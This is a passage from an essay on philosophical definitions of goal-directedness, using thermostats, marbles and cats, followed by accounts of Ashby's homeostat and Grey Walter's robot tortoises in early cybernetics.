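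A marble in a bowl seems to do the same thing. If it is pushed up any side, it rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom after a few swings, unless the push sends it over the rim. Nagel discussed this case himself, along with a pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind, which Taylor had used against Rosenblueth and Wiener. Nagel did not want to say that the marble has a goal.

He took his answer from Sommerhoff. The variables in the definition must be independent of each other, a requirement that Nagel called orthogonality and that Okasha finds somewhat obscure. It is meant to exclude results that simply follow from physical law. The room's temperature and the furnace are independent because physical law allows the room to be cold while the furnace is off. The marble's position on the slope and the force that pulls it back are not independent, because gravity and the shape of the bowl fix the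 force at every point.

Somebody can cut the thermostat's wire and leave the room and the furnace as they were, but nobody can remove the force on the marble without changing the bowl or the marble's weight. This seems a real difference, even though the wiring fixes what the furnace does just as firmly as the bowl and the marble's weight fix the force. An observer could not see the difference from a record of disturbances and returns, so Nagel had to add something about mechanism to a definition that was supposed to be about behaviour.

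Tugby asks why anyone should exclude the marble. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, the marble could have very little of it, since it returns under a narrow range of conditions but not once someone takes it out of the bowl. This view is consistent, but it would also give a goal to every hanging lamp and every pond that settles after a stone lands in it. The 1943 classification excluded such things more simply, because a marble gets its energy from the push and its behaviour is therefore passive, whereas the furnace restores the room's temperature by burning its own fuel.

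In a later paper, Nagel gave his reason for staying close to behaviour by comparing his view with two others, which Okasha describes. One ties goals to an agent's intentions, which Nagel thought could not account for a tadpole's development into a frog. The other, which the biologist Ernst Mayr defended, says that a process has a goal if an evolved program controls it and encodes its endpoint. Nagel objected that people judge whether a process has a goal without seeing any program. Okasha replies that the objection confuses how people find out about a goal with what it is to have one. He is right, just as a physician who recognises measles by the rash is still diagnosing the disease that causes it. His reply applies to every purely behavioural definition.

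### Scheffler: no goal, failed goals and too many goals

Israel Scheffler raised the missing-goal problem against the 1943 definition in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), published before Nagel's book. One of his examples is a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole.

The later definitions avoid the original form of this problem because none of them requires the goal to send signals. The thermostat's goal is a state, such as the room being at 20 °C. When the room is at 15 °C, that state doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't need to, because the furnace responds to the strip's present temperature.

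But the cat also fails to catch anything, and failure is a problem even for definitions that don't mention signals. Under Sommerhoff's definition, a correlation exists only if the response leads to the result. Nagel's definition allows for a system that is on its way to G, but a room with a dead furnace is getting colder. Under both definitions, the thermostat seems to lose its goal when it fails to reach it. Tugby considers this the most serious difficulty for the whole approach.

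Braithwaite's definition does better because the variancy includes conditions that may never arise. The cat's crouching is plastic because it would lead to a mouse if there were one. Likewise, the room with the wide-open window would reach 20 if someone closed the window. The dead furnace is a harder case because the definition does not determine where the system ends. If the furnace belongs to the environment, the thermostat still has its goal, because its behaviour would warm the room if the furnace worked. If the furnace is part of the system, the system in its present state cannot warm the room under any ordinary conditions, so it no longer has the goal.

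Tugby himself holds that goal-directedness depends on powers, which are real, present capabilities that a thing has whether or not it ever exercises them. For example, a knife that never cuts anything can still cut. He argues that powers are directed at ends by nature, so no one can reduce goals to mechanical facts. The idea of a capability helps with the wide-open window but not much with the furnace, because someone still has to decide whether the capability belongs to the thermostat alone or to the thermostat and furnace together.

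Counting what would happen in other conditions also leads to Scheffler's problem of too many goals. In some conditions, the cat's crouching would lead its owner to bring it a bowl of cream, so by this definition the cat is waiting for cream as well as for mice. The thermostat's behaviour causes fuel to burn in almost any cold weather, but nobody thinks that burning fuel is its goal.

Sommerhoff's and Nagel's definitions require a goal to be something that the system holds steady, or restores, against changes that would otherwise upset it. This excludes fuel use, because the furnace burns twice as much with the window ajar as with it shut, and no part of the system compensates for the increase. But the heated room holds several things steady at once. The strip and the air stay near 20 degrees, the water in the pipes stays liquid, and the owner stays comfortable. As long as these all stay steady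 together, an observer can't tell by watching which of them is the goal.

With the lamp on, the system holds the strip at about 20 degrees while the room cools to 15. The best candidate for the thermostat's goal is therefore the temperature of the strip, even though people buy thermostats to control the temperature of the room. Nagel required that G be distinctive of the system, but that requirement seems too vague to use in choosing between the two temperatures.

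### Wright and the consequences of behaviour

Larry Wright, an American philosopher, proposed a different kind of definition in 1972 and developed it in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). On his definition, behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency. The second condition handles both the fuel and the cream counterexamples. In the cream case, the cat's reason for crouching is not that crouching tends to bring cream.

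Whether the thermostat meets the condition depends on whether "because" covers only the immediate cause or earlier causes too. If somebody cuts the wire to the furnace, the contact still closes at 19, although closing it no longer warms anything. The cold strip closes the contact, and the usual effect of closing it plays no part. If only the immediate cause counts, the thermostat fails, as it failed Perry's test, and Perry's dog would pass.

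But the manufacturer installed the strip because such strips turn on the heat when rooms get cold, and would not have installed it otherwise. On this longer reading, the thermostat meets the definition, and so do the parts of animals, with natural selection in place of the manufacturer. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) explains the human eye this way. Sight helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so the genes that improved it accumulated and produced the eye we have now.

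The longer reading makes Wright's definition an origin criterion. The dead furnace and the wide-open window are then not counterexamples, because neither changes why the strip is there. But if a manufacturer made one thermostat and another came together by chance, only the first would have a goal, even if the two matched part for part. In this case Perry's view, that a mechanism's origin is irrelevant, is easier to accept than Wright's.

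Wright illustrates the difference between a goal and a function with freshwater plankton, small organisms that change their depth during the day. According to Wright, experiments with artificial light can establish that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them constant. Its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha suggests that the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but he accepts that goal and function can differ. By the same reasoning, the thermostat's goal is to keep its strip at 20 degrees, and its function is to keep the room warm. This fits the thermostat's behaviour with the lamp better than any other description. It also means that we can't always tell what a device is steering by from the reason it exists.

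### Goals as useful descriptions

Some writers stopped looking for a property that all goal-directed systems share and asked instead when it is useful to describe a system as having beliefs and desires. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone taking the physical stance traces the physics of its circuits, and someone taking the design stance follows its program, assuming that it works as designed. Both are possible in principle but hopeless in practice if the program is good. It is then better to take the intentional stance and work out which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has.

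Dennett calls something an intentional system if the intentional stance works for explaining and predicting it. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) says that any object qualifies if people can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett did not claim that such systems really have beliefs and desires, and he described the choice of stance as pragmatic.

McCarthy went further and applied the idea to the thermostat, partly, he admitted, as a provocation. He gave it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He gave it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs and goals to a machine when they express the same information about the machine that they would about a person. He thought it useful when it helps someone understand,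 predict or repair the machine. He conceded that people understand thermostats well enough without it.

McCarthy's account gives the most natural description of the two cases that cause problems for the other definitions. When the wires to the furnace are cut, he would still say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold, because saying so helps whoever has to fix it. The thermostat still has its goal but cannot reach it. When a lamp warms the strip, the thermostat falsely believes that the room is warm enough. When McCarthy's own house was too hot upstairs, he wondered which controller had the false belief and found that none did. One had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck.

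In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) treated the claim that a thermostat has beliefs as a sign that a theory of mind had gone badly wrong. He agreed that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but he thought they were speaking metaphorically. Tools are extensions of human purposes, he argued, so people find it natural to describe them as having states of mind. A real belief can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and the "hunk of metal on the wall" has no such states. Searle also held that the difference between things with minds and things without must lie in the things themselves. Otherwise, an observer could decide that hurricanes have minds and people do not.

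Searle said that he was asserting his main point without argument. In his view, the study of the mind begins with the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, and a theory that denies this is false. One commentator on *Minds, brains, and programs* objected that he simply attributed mental states to himself, other people and pets without saying what they had in common. The complaint is fair, but a reader can share Searle's starting point without being able to say this, just as people could tell gold from brass before they knew any chemistry.

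In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) denied that his view implied that all machines have beliefs. He excluded light switches and calculators because ascribing beliefs to them isn't the best way to express what we know about them. But he thought it was sometimes useful to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. For example, one can tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot, and the child will understand what is going to happen. McCarthy compared the thermostat with the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need a number system just to count that far.

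The hurricane is a weak objection because saying that it wants to reach the coast doesn't help to predict where it will go next. Whether a prediction succeeds depends on the system, not on the person who makes it. If someone expects the room to stay near 20 degrees whether or not the window is ajar, they will be right because of how the strip, the contact and the furnace are connected, and these would work the same way if nobody had predicted anything.

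The successful predictions establish that connection, but a wiring diagram predicts the same behaviour without beliefs or desires. The usefulness of describing the thermostat in these terms also depends on the user. Talk of fooling the thermostat helps the child, who does not know about metal strips, but adds little for the engineer, who does. It would be odd if the thermostat had a purpose for one of them and not for the other.

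Usefulness also doesn't determine which purpose a thing has. In McCarthy's description, the thermostat wants the room at 20 and has a false belief about the room's temperature. In another description, it wants the strip at 20 and has a true belief about the strip's temperature. Both descriptions predict the same switching, with or without the lamp. McCarthy doubted that systems of practical interest would allow radically different descriptions that were equally good, but the household thermostat is a small counterexample.

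So usefulness in prediction justifies using the word "purpose", but it does not show that the system has a purpose in Ducasse and Taylor's sense, in which belief and desire cause the act. Beckner (1969), in *Function and teleology*, gives a reason to keep the word. He argued that scientists could describe every such phenomenon without the language of goals, but that they would be sorting the parts of the system differently rather than translating, and might lose sight of the causal relations that interested them. For example, a heating engineer who records every bend of the thermostat's strip has left nothing out, but may not notice that the room stays at the same temperature.

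### Four tests

The definitions differ on what a goal is, but they suggest experiments that people on all sides can use. The experimenter must name the supposed goal beforehand, because one can always find a goal afterwards that fits what happened.

The simplest test is to disturb the system and see whether it returns to its earlier state. The thermostat passes when the window is ajar, but not when it is wide open or the day is hot. The marble also passes, so returning is weak evidence of a goal unless the disturbances vary widely or the system has to use its own resources to make the correction.

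A harder test is to block the usual route and leave another one open. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, repeats Sommerhoff's example of a rat that has learned to run through a maze to a box of food. If the experimenter floods the maze, the rat swims to the box, so it can't have learned only a chain of running movements. A thermostat whose furnace is dead does not turn on an electric heater in the same room. An engineer could wire the heater in as a reserve, and the thermostat would then pass this test. The experimenter would have to find a block that the engineer had not provided for.

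Removing the goal shows whether the goal itself is guiding the system. If the cat stays at the hole after the mouse has gone, something in the cat keeps it there. How long it stays also matters, because a cat that gives up after an hour is responding to its lack of success. The thermostat with the dead furnace keeps its circuit closed indefinitely and never responds to the failure. McCarthy imagined a better heating system that would detect whether its actions had worked, report failures and adapt to them.

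A false signal separates what a system responds to from its supposed goal. The artificial light does this for the plankton, and the lamp does it for the thermostat, which keeps regulating the temperature of its own strip. If a second thermometer across the room allowed the system to correct for the lamp, there would be better reason to call the room's temperature the goal. A second lamp could distort that thermometer's reading too, so the test only narrows the possibilities. People are harder to mislead for long because they have other ways to check the temperature, and someone who is shivering while the thermometer on the wall reads 20 °C will sooner or later move the lamp.

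## Ashby's homeostat: adaptation by random change

A thermostat wired backwards turns the furnace on when the room is warm and off when it is cold, and keeps doing so. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, wanted to know what kind of machine could correct such a mistake by itself. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked what sort of thermostat could start as a random assembly of parts and rearrange them until it held the temperature steady.

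### The kitten and the fire

A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it or walk almost into it. As a grown cat, it sits where the heat is moderate, moves closer when the fire burns low, and jumps away if a hot coal falls out. Ashby wanted to explain what changes inside the animal, and why the change is usually for the better. He assumed that animals and machines are determinate, meaning that the same state always leads to the same behaviour. He also refused to say that an animal does something because it will be useful later, since the usefulness was what he had to explain.

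Whether a nerve cell's activity is correct depends on what the other cells, the body and its surroundings are doing. For example, an engine-driver who sees a red light bends his elbow to close the throttle, but if he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. Genes can't specify all the correct combinations in advance, because by the estimates of the time a human being had only about 50,000 genes and 10 billion nerve cells.

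Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the animal's "essential variables" within the limits its body can tolerate. Blood sugar, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and inborn mechanisms in the liver, pancreas and kidneys keep it there. A cat that has learned where to sit likewise keeps its skin temperature within limits. On this view, being adapted means that the animal and its surroundings together form a stable system, which recovers after a disturbance and keeps the essential variables within their limits. Nobody can establish this by examining the cat alone, because joining two systems may make stable ones unstable or unstable ones stable.

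McDougall had described a guinea-pig that runs back to its hole however often someone turns it aside. He chose it to show behaviour that no mechanism could explain. Ashby quoted the passage and remarked that McDougall could hardly have found a clearer example of stability.

Ashby himself raised an obvious weakness in the criterion. A Roman soldier killed Archimedes, but it seems absurd to conclude that the soldier was better adapted. Ashby replied only that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. The criterion also includes the pendulum, which he willingly described as goal-seeking, although Nagel had taken care to exclude such systems. Stability alone therefore could not distinguish a brain from a pendulum. Ashby added a way for an unstable system to become stable.

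### Four magnets and their switches

Ashby's 1948 homeostat consists of four similar units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water. Electrodes at the ends of the trough create a voltage gradient in the water, so the voltage the wire picks up depends on where the magnet is pointing. A valve converts this voltage into an output current, which is zero when the magnet is central and grows as the magnet swings away. The current's direction depends on whether the magnet swings left or right.

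Each unit sends its current to the other three and can also feed it back to itself. The incoming currents pass through coils beside the magnet and turn it. On the way to each coil, one component sets the direction of the current and another sets how much of it gets through. If x₁ to x₄ are the angles of the four magnets, then to a good approximation each one changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄

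where the a's are the settings of these components. In the simplest case, a single unit feeds back only to itself, and dx/dt = ax. If a is negative, a push dies away and the magnet returns to the centre. If a is positive, the magnet swings further and further out.

So far this is only an elaborate servomechanism that somebody has to adjust by hand. Ashby then gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position puts different settings into the circuit, and he took their values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings to about 45° from the centre, its current closes a relay, which moves that unit's switch on by one position. If the magnet is still that far out two or three seconds later, the switch moves again.

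The homeostat can improve only by random change, because nothing in it works out which setting would be better or which way to look. It keeps a setting if the magnets stay within 45° and otherwise replaces it. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006), a set of lecture slides on Ashby's theory, describes it as double feedback. One loop runs between the organism and its surroundings, and the other runs from the essential variables to the settings that control the first loop.

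Ashby took the values for the switches from the table of random numbers when he built the machine. The values then stayed fixed, and each switch went through them in order, so if the homeostat started twice from exactly the same state, it would try the same settings in the same sequence. The settings are random only in the sense that they are unrelated to the problem the machine is about to face.

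### The recorded trials

In the simplest trial, a single unit fed back to itself. When Ashby pushed the magnet, it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection by hand, which made the unit unstable. The magnet moved past its limit, the switch advanced one position, and the new setting happened to make the unit stable again. When he reversed the connection again, that setting no longer worked. The next three settings also failed, and the fourth restored stability.

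This problem is very easy because any setting with the right sign will solve it. If about half the settings had the right sign, the first one tried had about an even chance of succeeding. The trial shows that the mechanism works, but not how much it can do.

Ashby also ran a trial with two units. Suppose a push on unit 1 moves unit 2 the same way, and unit 2 then pushes unit 1 back. This pair is stable. When Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, each swing reinforced itself. The switch in unit 1 then moved to a setting that reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and the pair was stable again. The second reversal compensated exactly for the first, although no part of the machine held a record of his change.

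After finishing the homeostat, Ashby looked for complications he had not thought of while building it. In one test, he used a light glass fibre to join the magnets of two of three interacting units, so that they could only move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved on until they reached settings that restored stability. When he gently lifted the fibre off, the system became unstable again, so the new settings had depended on the fibre.

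This is the best evidence in the book because the homeostat overcame an obstacle that the engineer had not provided for, a demand that the thermostat's reserve heater could not meet. The homeostat is also plastic in a stronger sense than the thermostat, which has only one way of reaching its temperature. However, Ashby still supplied the settings, and if none of them had suited the fibre, the switches would have kept turning for ever.

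Ashby compared the machine with an automatic pilot that somebody has connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. When the plane rolls a little to the right, this autopilot rolls it further to the right, and it persists in the mistake to the very end. A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake at first, but the growing roll would start its switches moving until it reached a setting that brought the plane level. (He did not discuss how the passengers would feel about the trials in between.)

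Ashby also trained the machine by punishment. He pushed magnet 1, and if magnet 2 moved the same way, he forced magnet 3 past its limit. Magnet 2 moved the same way in the first two tests and the opposite way in the next three. The trainer is part of the machine's surroundings here, and he makes a habit he dislikes unstable by punishing it.

Perry objects that a thermostat responds in the same way whatever the result. The homeostat passes his test, because in these trials it drops a way of responding that has bad results and keeps one that does not. It still has nothing like expectation in Perry's sense, since before the switch reaches a setting, no state of the machine represents what that setting will do.

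### The cost of random search

A natural objection is that the homeostat only searches, like someone trying every key on a ring, and doesn't learn. In March 1952 Ashby spoke on *Homeostasis* at the ninth Macy conference, one of a series of ten meetings on feedback in living things and societies. He acknowledged most of the difficulties in his book, published the same year. He claimed only "rudimentary" learning and memory for the machine, meaning that an experience changes its later behaviour for the better and that the change lasts. He also accepted that it searches, and defined trial and error as a process in which each trial is no better than the last, "but only different".

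Ashby's defence was that blind search can be enough if something rejects the failures, as happens in natural selection. He took an example from the biologist Herbert Jennings, who let a cloud of carmine grains drift onto Stentor, a single-celled pond animal. The animal bent aside, reversed the water current made by its hairs, contracted into its tube, and then broke loose and swam away.

Whether blind search is enough depends on how long it takes. Suppose success requires ten conditions, and a random setting has an independent 1/2 chance of meeting each one. If all ten must be met in the same trial, the chance of success is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the search takes 1,024 trials on average.

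Now suppose that the machine keeps each condition once it has met it, and tries again only for the rest. After one round about five conditions remain, after two rounds two or three, and after three rounds one or two. The chance that all ten are right by the end of round r is

(1 − (1/2)ʳ)¹⁰

This is 26 per cent after three rounds, 52 per cent after four and 73 per cent after five, and the average is 4.7 rounds. At two and a half seconds a trial, the machine that keeps its successes takes about 12 seconds, while the one that doesn't takes 43 minutes.

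The gap grows very fast with the number of conditions. In Ashby's example there are a thousand variables, each with a 1/2 chance of becoming stable in any second. If all must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they become stable one after another, it is 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes (he printed 8, apparently by mistake). If all are tried at once and each stays stable once it becomes stable, it is about 11 seconds.

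The homeostat cannot reliably keep partial successes, because every magnet acts on every other and a change of setting in one unit can ruin what was working in the rest. Ashby concluded that a much larger homeostat would have practically no chance of becoming stable. If people were built that way, each would have to wait for a single lucky setting that gave them all their adult abilities at once, and they "would wait for ever".

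### Keeping what works

The machine also fails to keep old solutions, as Ashby plainly said. If it adapts to one set of conditions, then to another, and is then returned to the first, it has to adapt from scratch. A child who learns two times three doesn't forget two times two, and the person with the key ring can remember which key fitted which door.

A single setting can sometimes serve two sets of conditions. In one trial Ashby put bars across two of the troughs so that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its magnet was on one side of the centre, and with unit 3 when it was on the other. The original setting was unstable with unit 2. The next was stable with unit 2 but not with unit 3. The third was stable with unit 3 but no longer with unit 2, so the machine had lost half of the solution during its search for the other half. After two more steps it reached a setting that worked with both.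 The search is tolerable for two conditions, but for twenty, each with a chance of one in ten, Ashby calculated a wait of 3.2 billion centuries.

His remedy takes up most of the later chapters. He proposed that in a brain, and in most natural surroundings, many variables stay constant for much of the time. The pressure on a car's brake pedal, for example, is constant for long stretches. When all the variables that link two parts of a system are constant, neither part can affect the other, so the two are temporarily independent. A learner-driver who tries to change gear may find the car heading for the pavement. Later the same driver can change gear without affecting the steering, although the two skills still have to work together at a sharp corner.

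Ashby imagined a large system made of many small ultrastable ones, joined through variables of this sort, and called it multistable. Each small system has its own limits and settings, so a failure in one changes only its own settings. The whole system adapts piece by piece without being told to, because a setting that stabilises four variables turns up far more often than one that stabilises eight. Partial solutions therefore come first, and once they are stable they stay.

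Sometimes the parts have to be learned in order. A puppy cannot learn to catch rabbits until it has learned to run. A falconer trains a hawk to come to a dead pigeon a few yards away, then thirty, then a thousand, before letting it fly at living prey. At each stage the earlier skill acts as a fixed part of the surroundings to which the next one must adapt.

This answers the calculation as long as the problem can be divided into parts. If twenty conditions depend on each other at every moment, there are no partial successes to keep, and Ashby accepted that some surroundings are too closely connected for any organism to adapt to. A second difficulty is that nothing in his scheme puts different habits in different places in the brain, so the trial and error that produces a new habit can upset the settings behind an old one.

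Ashby pointed out that new learning interferes with old in people too. Müller and Pilzecker (1900) gave people a lesson and tested them half an hour later. Those who rested in between recalled 56 per cent of it, and those who learned something else recalled 26 per cent. Ashby wanted his artificial brain to fail where living brains fail, and took the match as support. This support is fairly weak, since almost any store that puts new records where old ones were will show such interference.

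Ashby appealed to natural selection to argue that blind trials could co-ordinate a whole human brain. Natural selection had co-ordinated the reflexes of the spinal cord through an enormous number of trials, even though each new reflex might have upset the old ones. An adult who puts the cap on a fountain pen without damaging the nib has also had a great many trials, with buttonholes, keyholes, needles and corks. Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof and that there was almost no direct evidence of suitable switches in living nerve.

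In the later edition, Ashby claimed more broadly that every isolated determinate system goes towards a state of equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an admiring notebook page last updated in 2025, objects that this is overstated, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle. The homeostat doesn't depend on the broader claim, because Ashby supplied the water it needs to damp its magnets and a switch position that works.

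### The 45-degree limit

Ashby also decided what would count as failure in the machine, and he set the limit at 45°. A designer can change the goal of an ultrastable system by moving such limits. Ashby showed that changing the system's connection to the outside has the same effect. Suppose a system changes its settings whenever one of its variables leaves the range from 0 to 10, and that this variable receives the value 5a − 20, where a is some outside quantity. The system will settle only when a lies between 4 and 6. If the connection instead passes on 5a + 5, the system will settle only when a lies between −1 and 1. Its goal for a has moved from 5 to 0 without any change inside the system.

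Ashby set the homeostat's goal, but he argued that animals do not choose their own goals either. A kitten does not choose the temperature at which its skin burns. Its genes determine which variables are essential and what their limits are, and natural selection shaped the genes. Ashby listed six things that inheritance would have to specify for an ultrastable animal of any size, including the essential variables and the provision of switches. The rest could come from trial and error. In the same year, he asked in a separate paper whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer.

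This is a good answer to an origin criterion. If a goal that comes from outside isn't a real goal, kittens have none either. But the answer leaves out that a kitten dies if it stays in the fire, while nothing happens to the homeostat if a magnet stays at 60°, except that a switch keeps clicking.

Di Paolo sees a related problem with the idea of an essential variable. If a variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, it is hard to see in what sense it was essential. Ashby partly answered this by requiring the switches to move well before the variable reached its fatal value. An animal therefore needs a warning limit as well as a fatal limit. The homeostat's warning limit doesn't protect it from anything, because the machine has no fatal limit.

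The two limits can also differ in a living creature. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a small child she had fractured and dislocated her elbow without complaint, crawled over rocks until her hands and knees had lost their skin, and leaned against a hot stove until her mother smelled burning. These injuries did not make her change what she did.

The same gap allows the machine to succeed in ways that nobody would want. Its rule keeps any setting that holds the magnets inside 45°, which could include one that leaves a magnet swinging indefinitely at 40°. Ashby noticed such possibilities and expected small random knocks to eliminate them. In another trial he kept pushing magnet 1, and the switch in unit 2 moved until it reached a setting that let through hardly any of the disturbance, so unit 2 became stable by almost ceasing to respond. He compared this with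 a snail that stops withdrawing into its shell after repeated taps on its support. It would be a poor solution for a cat beside a fire, which must keep responding to the fire to stay warm.

Di Paolo describes a later robot, from 2000, whose warning limits have no obvious connection to its task. An evolutionary procedure produced robots that moved toward a light and whose artificial neurons were seldom too active or too quiet. When a neuron left its normal range, its connections began to change. Di Paolo then swapped the robot's left and right light sensors. The robot became internally unstable, its connections changed, and eventually it moved toward the light again. Presumably it recovered because evolution had selected for both properties together, so that the robot could be stable only while it was approaching the light. The designer had set the limits on the neurons but had not specified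 how the robot should cope with swapped sensors.

To explain why a monkey recovers its co-ordination after a surgeon has crossed the nerves to its arm muscles, Ashby had to assume that clumsy movement itself drives something in the brain past a limit. That may be true, but a similar assumption could be made to explain any recovery, so the monkey's recovery does not support his theory until someone finds the limit independently.

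### Hidden switches and apparent spontaneity

People had long disagreed about whether animals are strictly determinate or capable of spontaneous change. Ashby thought both sides could be right because they were describing different sets of variables.

Suppose an observer can see the homeostat's four magnets but not its switches. On Monday he pushes magnet 1 down from the centre, and magnet 2 follows it down. On Tuesday he gives the same push from the same starting position, and magnet 2 goes up. Nothing he has recorded explains the difference, so he may well say the machine changed its behaviour of its own accord. A colleague who has also recorded the four switches knows that one of them moved on Monday night. The eight variables she has recorded always determine, together, what happens next.

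Ashby also argued from behaviour to mechanism. A pharmacologist finds that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Something must have changed overnight but stayed constant during each set of tests, or the results would not have been regular. So an isolated determinate system that shows several regular ways of behaving must contain something that acts like a switch. He later treated memory similarly, as something an observer infers when part of a machine is hidden.

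He considered whether the change was pure chance, and replied that chance would not explain the regularity before and after it. This does not quite rule out chance, because a single chance event in the night could have moved a hidden switch, which then stayed where it was. The regularity shows that something stored a state, but not that the change of state had a cause. An observer who cannot open the case cannot tell a determinate machine with hidden switches from one whose switches move by chance, so behaviour that looks spontaneous is not evidence for or against determinism.

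## Grey Walter's tortoises: learning by association

Grey Walter compared Ashby's homeostat to a cat or a dog by the fire, which stirs only when something disturbs it, finds another comfortable position and goes back to sleep. Rettschlag (2025), in *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter*, says that Walter named the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleepy machine. Walter wanted a machine that would go looking for things without waiting for a disturbance. He called it *Machina speculatrix*, though it became better known as a tortoise.

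Like the 1943 account of purpose, the idea for the tortoises came partly from work on gunnery. During the war, the psychologist Kenneth Craik came to Walter's laboratory to analyse the aiming errors of air gunners, and the two discussed goal-seeking machines. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reports that by December 1949 Walter was showing journalists two finished tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, which he and his wife Vivian had built at home. They were unreliable and needed frequent attention, according to UWE Bristol's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. In 1951 Walter's technician, Bunny Warren, built six better ones, three of which were shown at the Festival of Britain.

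### Two valves and four kinds of behaviour

Walter could not build a model with as many parts as a brain, but he suspected that the number of cells mattered less than the number of ways to connect them. By his calculation, 1,000 elements can be connected in about 10^300,000 ways. (If each element may or may not act on each of the thousand, there are a million possible connections, and so 2^1,000,000 ways to wire the circuit.) The number of different behaviours is smaller, because many circuits with different wiring behave alike.

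Walter listed seven possibilities for two elements, A and B: neither is active, only A is, only B is, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. He noted that an observer could recognise the first four by watching, but would have to interfere with the system to identify the last three.

A tortoise has two such elements, each a valve that controls a relay. It runs on three wheels. One motor drives the front wheel and another steers it, always turning it in the same direction. A photocell on the steering column always faces the way the front wheel is pointing. The shell hangs on a rubber mount, and a bump or a steep slope shifts it and closes a switch. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) and the circuit notes in *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) give the following states.

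| Condition | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | on | off | half speed | full speed |
| Moderate light | on | on | full speed | off |
| Bright light | off | on | full speed | half speed |
| Shell touching something | alternating | alternating | alternates between half and full | alternates between full and half |

In the dark, the tortoise creeps forward while its front wheel keeps turning, so it moves in loops. When the photocell faces a moderate light, relay 2 stops the steering and the tortoise speeds up. The wheel usually stops at an angle, so the tortoise curves away until the photocell loses the light. The steering then restarts and runs until the photocell faces the light again, which leaves the tortoise on a better heading. This negative feedback is cruder than that of the torpedo in the earlier calculation, which measured its error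 in degrees, because the tortoise registers only whether enough light is reaching the photocell.

Moderate light moves relay 2 because both valves amplify the photocell's signal before it reaches that relay. Relay 1 gets the signal after only one valve has amplified it, so it needs brighter light. The light reaching the tortoise falls with the square of its distance from the lamp, so it is sixteen times as bright at 1 foot as at 4 feet. If a lamp is just bright enough to move relay 2 from 4 feet away, and relay 1 needs sixteen times as much light, the tortoise will approach from 4 feet and turn away at 1 foot.

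When the shell touches something, the switch feeds the second valve's output back into the first. The amplifier becomes an oscillator and flips the relays about once a second, so the tortoise alternately turns and pushes until it gets clear. Light cannot attract it during this time. The oscillation continues for about a second after the shell swings free, which usually carries the tortoise past the obstacle.

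Walter remarked that two photocells would make the tortoise a better "self-directing missile" but a worse animal. With two, it would follow its beam more closely, but someone would first have to aim it roughly in the right direction.

### Exploration, choice and hunger

The car that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined would have driven into a wall and stayed there, but a tortoise does not get stuck this way. Holland published a long-exposure photograph of Elsie, with a candle on its back, getting past a fire-screen to reach another candle behind it. Judged by behaviour alone, Elsie resembles William James's Romeo rather than his iron filings.

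But nothing in the tortoise keeps the candle as its goal during the detour. It cannot respond to light while its shell is touching something, and afterwards it loops about until the photocell happens to face the candle again. If someone removed the candle in the meantime, the tortoise would spend no more time searching that side of the room than the other. The tortoise is a counterexample to the assumption behind James's test that anything which gets round an obstacle keeps its goal while doing so.

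"Exploration" is also a generous word, because an exploring animal usually finds something out, and the tortoise keeps no record of where it has been. Its loops do carry it over much of the floor, and an animal that moved like this might well be exploring.

Walter described a case in which behaviour suggests the wrong purpose. If the floor is covered with light objects, the tortoise pushes them aside on its way to and from a lamp, and some end up in a neat row against the wall. He explained this tidiness as the interaction of simple reflexes. Holland applies the same caution to Walter's claim that a tortoise seeks the best level of light rather than the brightest. In the photograph, Elsie approaches a lamp and circles it. Bright light may have repelled her, or she may have failed to get closer because she kept losing the light and finding it again.

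The claim about choice concerns two equal lights at equal distances. In the philosophical puzzle of Buridan's ass, the animal starves between two identical piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The tortoise does not get stuck, because its turning photocell faces one light before the other. Walter called this free will "in the sense of unpredictability", while granting that the mechanism was deterministic. He was right that a deterministic machine can break a tie, but the tortoise never compares the lights. If one were twice as bright, the tortoise could still start toward the dimmer one because the photocell faced it first. Holland also found the photograph of this trial puzzling. Elsie goes to the left-hand candle and then crosses to the right-hand one, but for the last half of the crossing no visible light is in the right place to have guided her.

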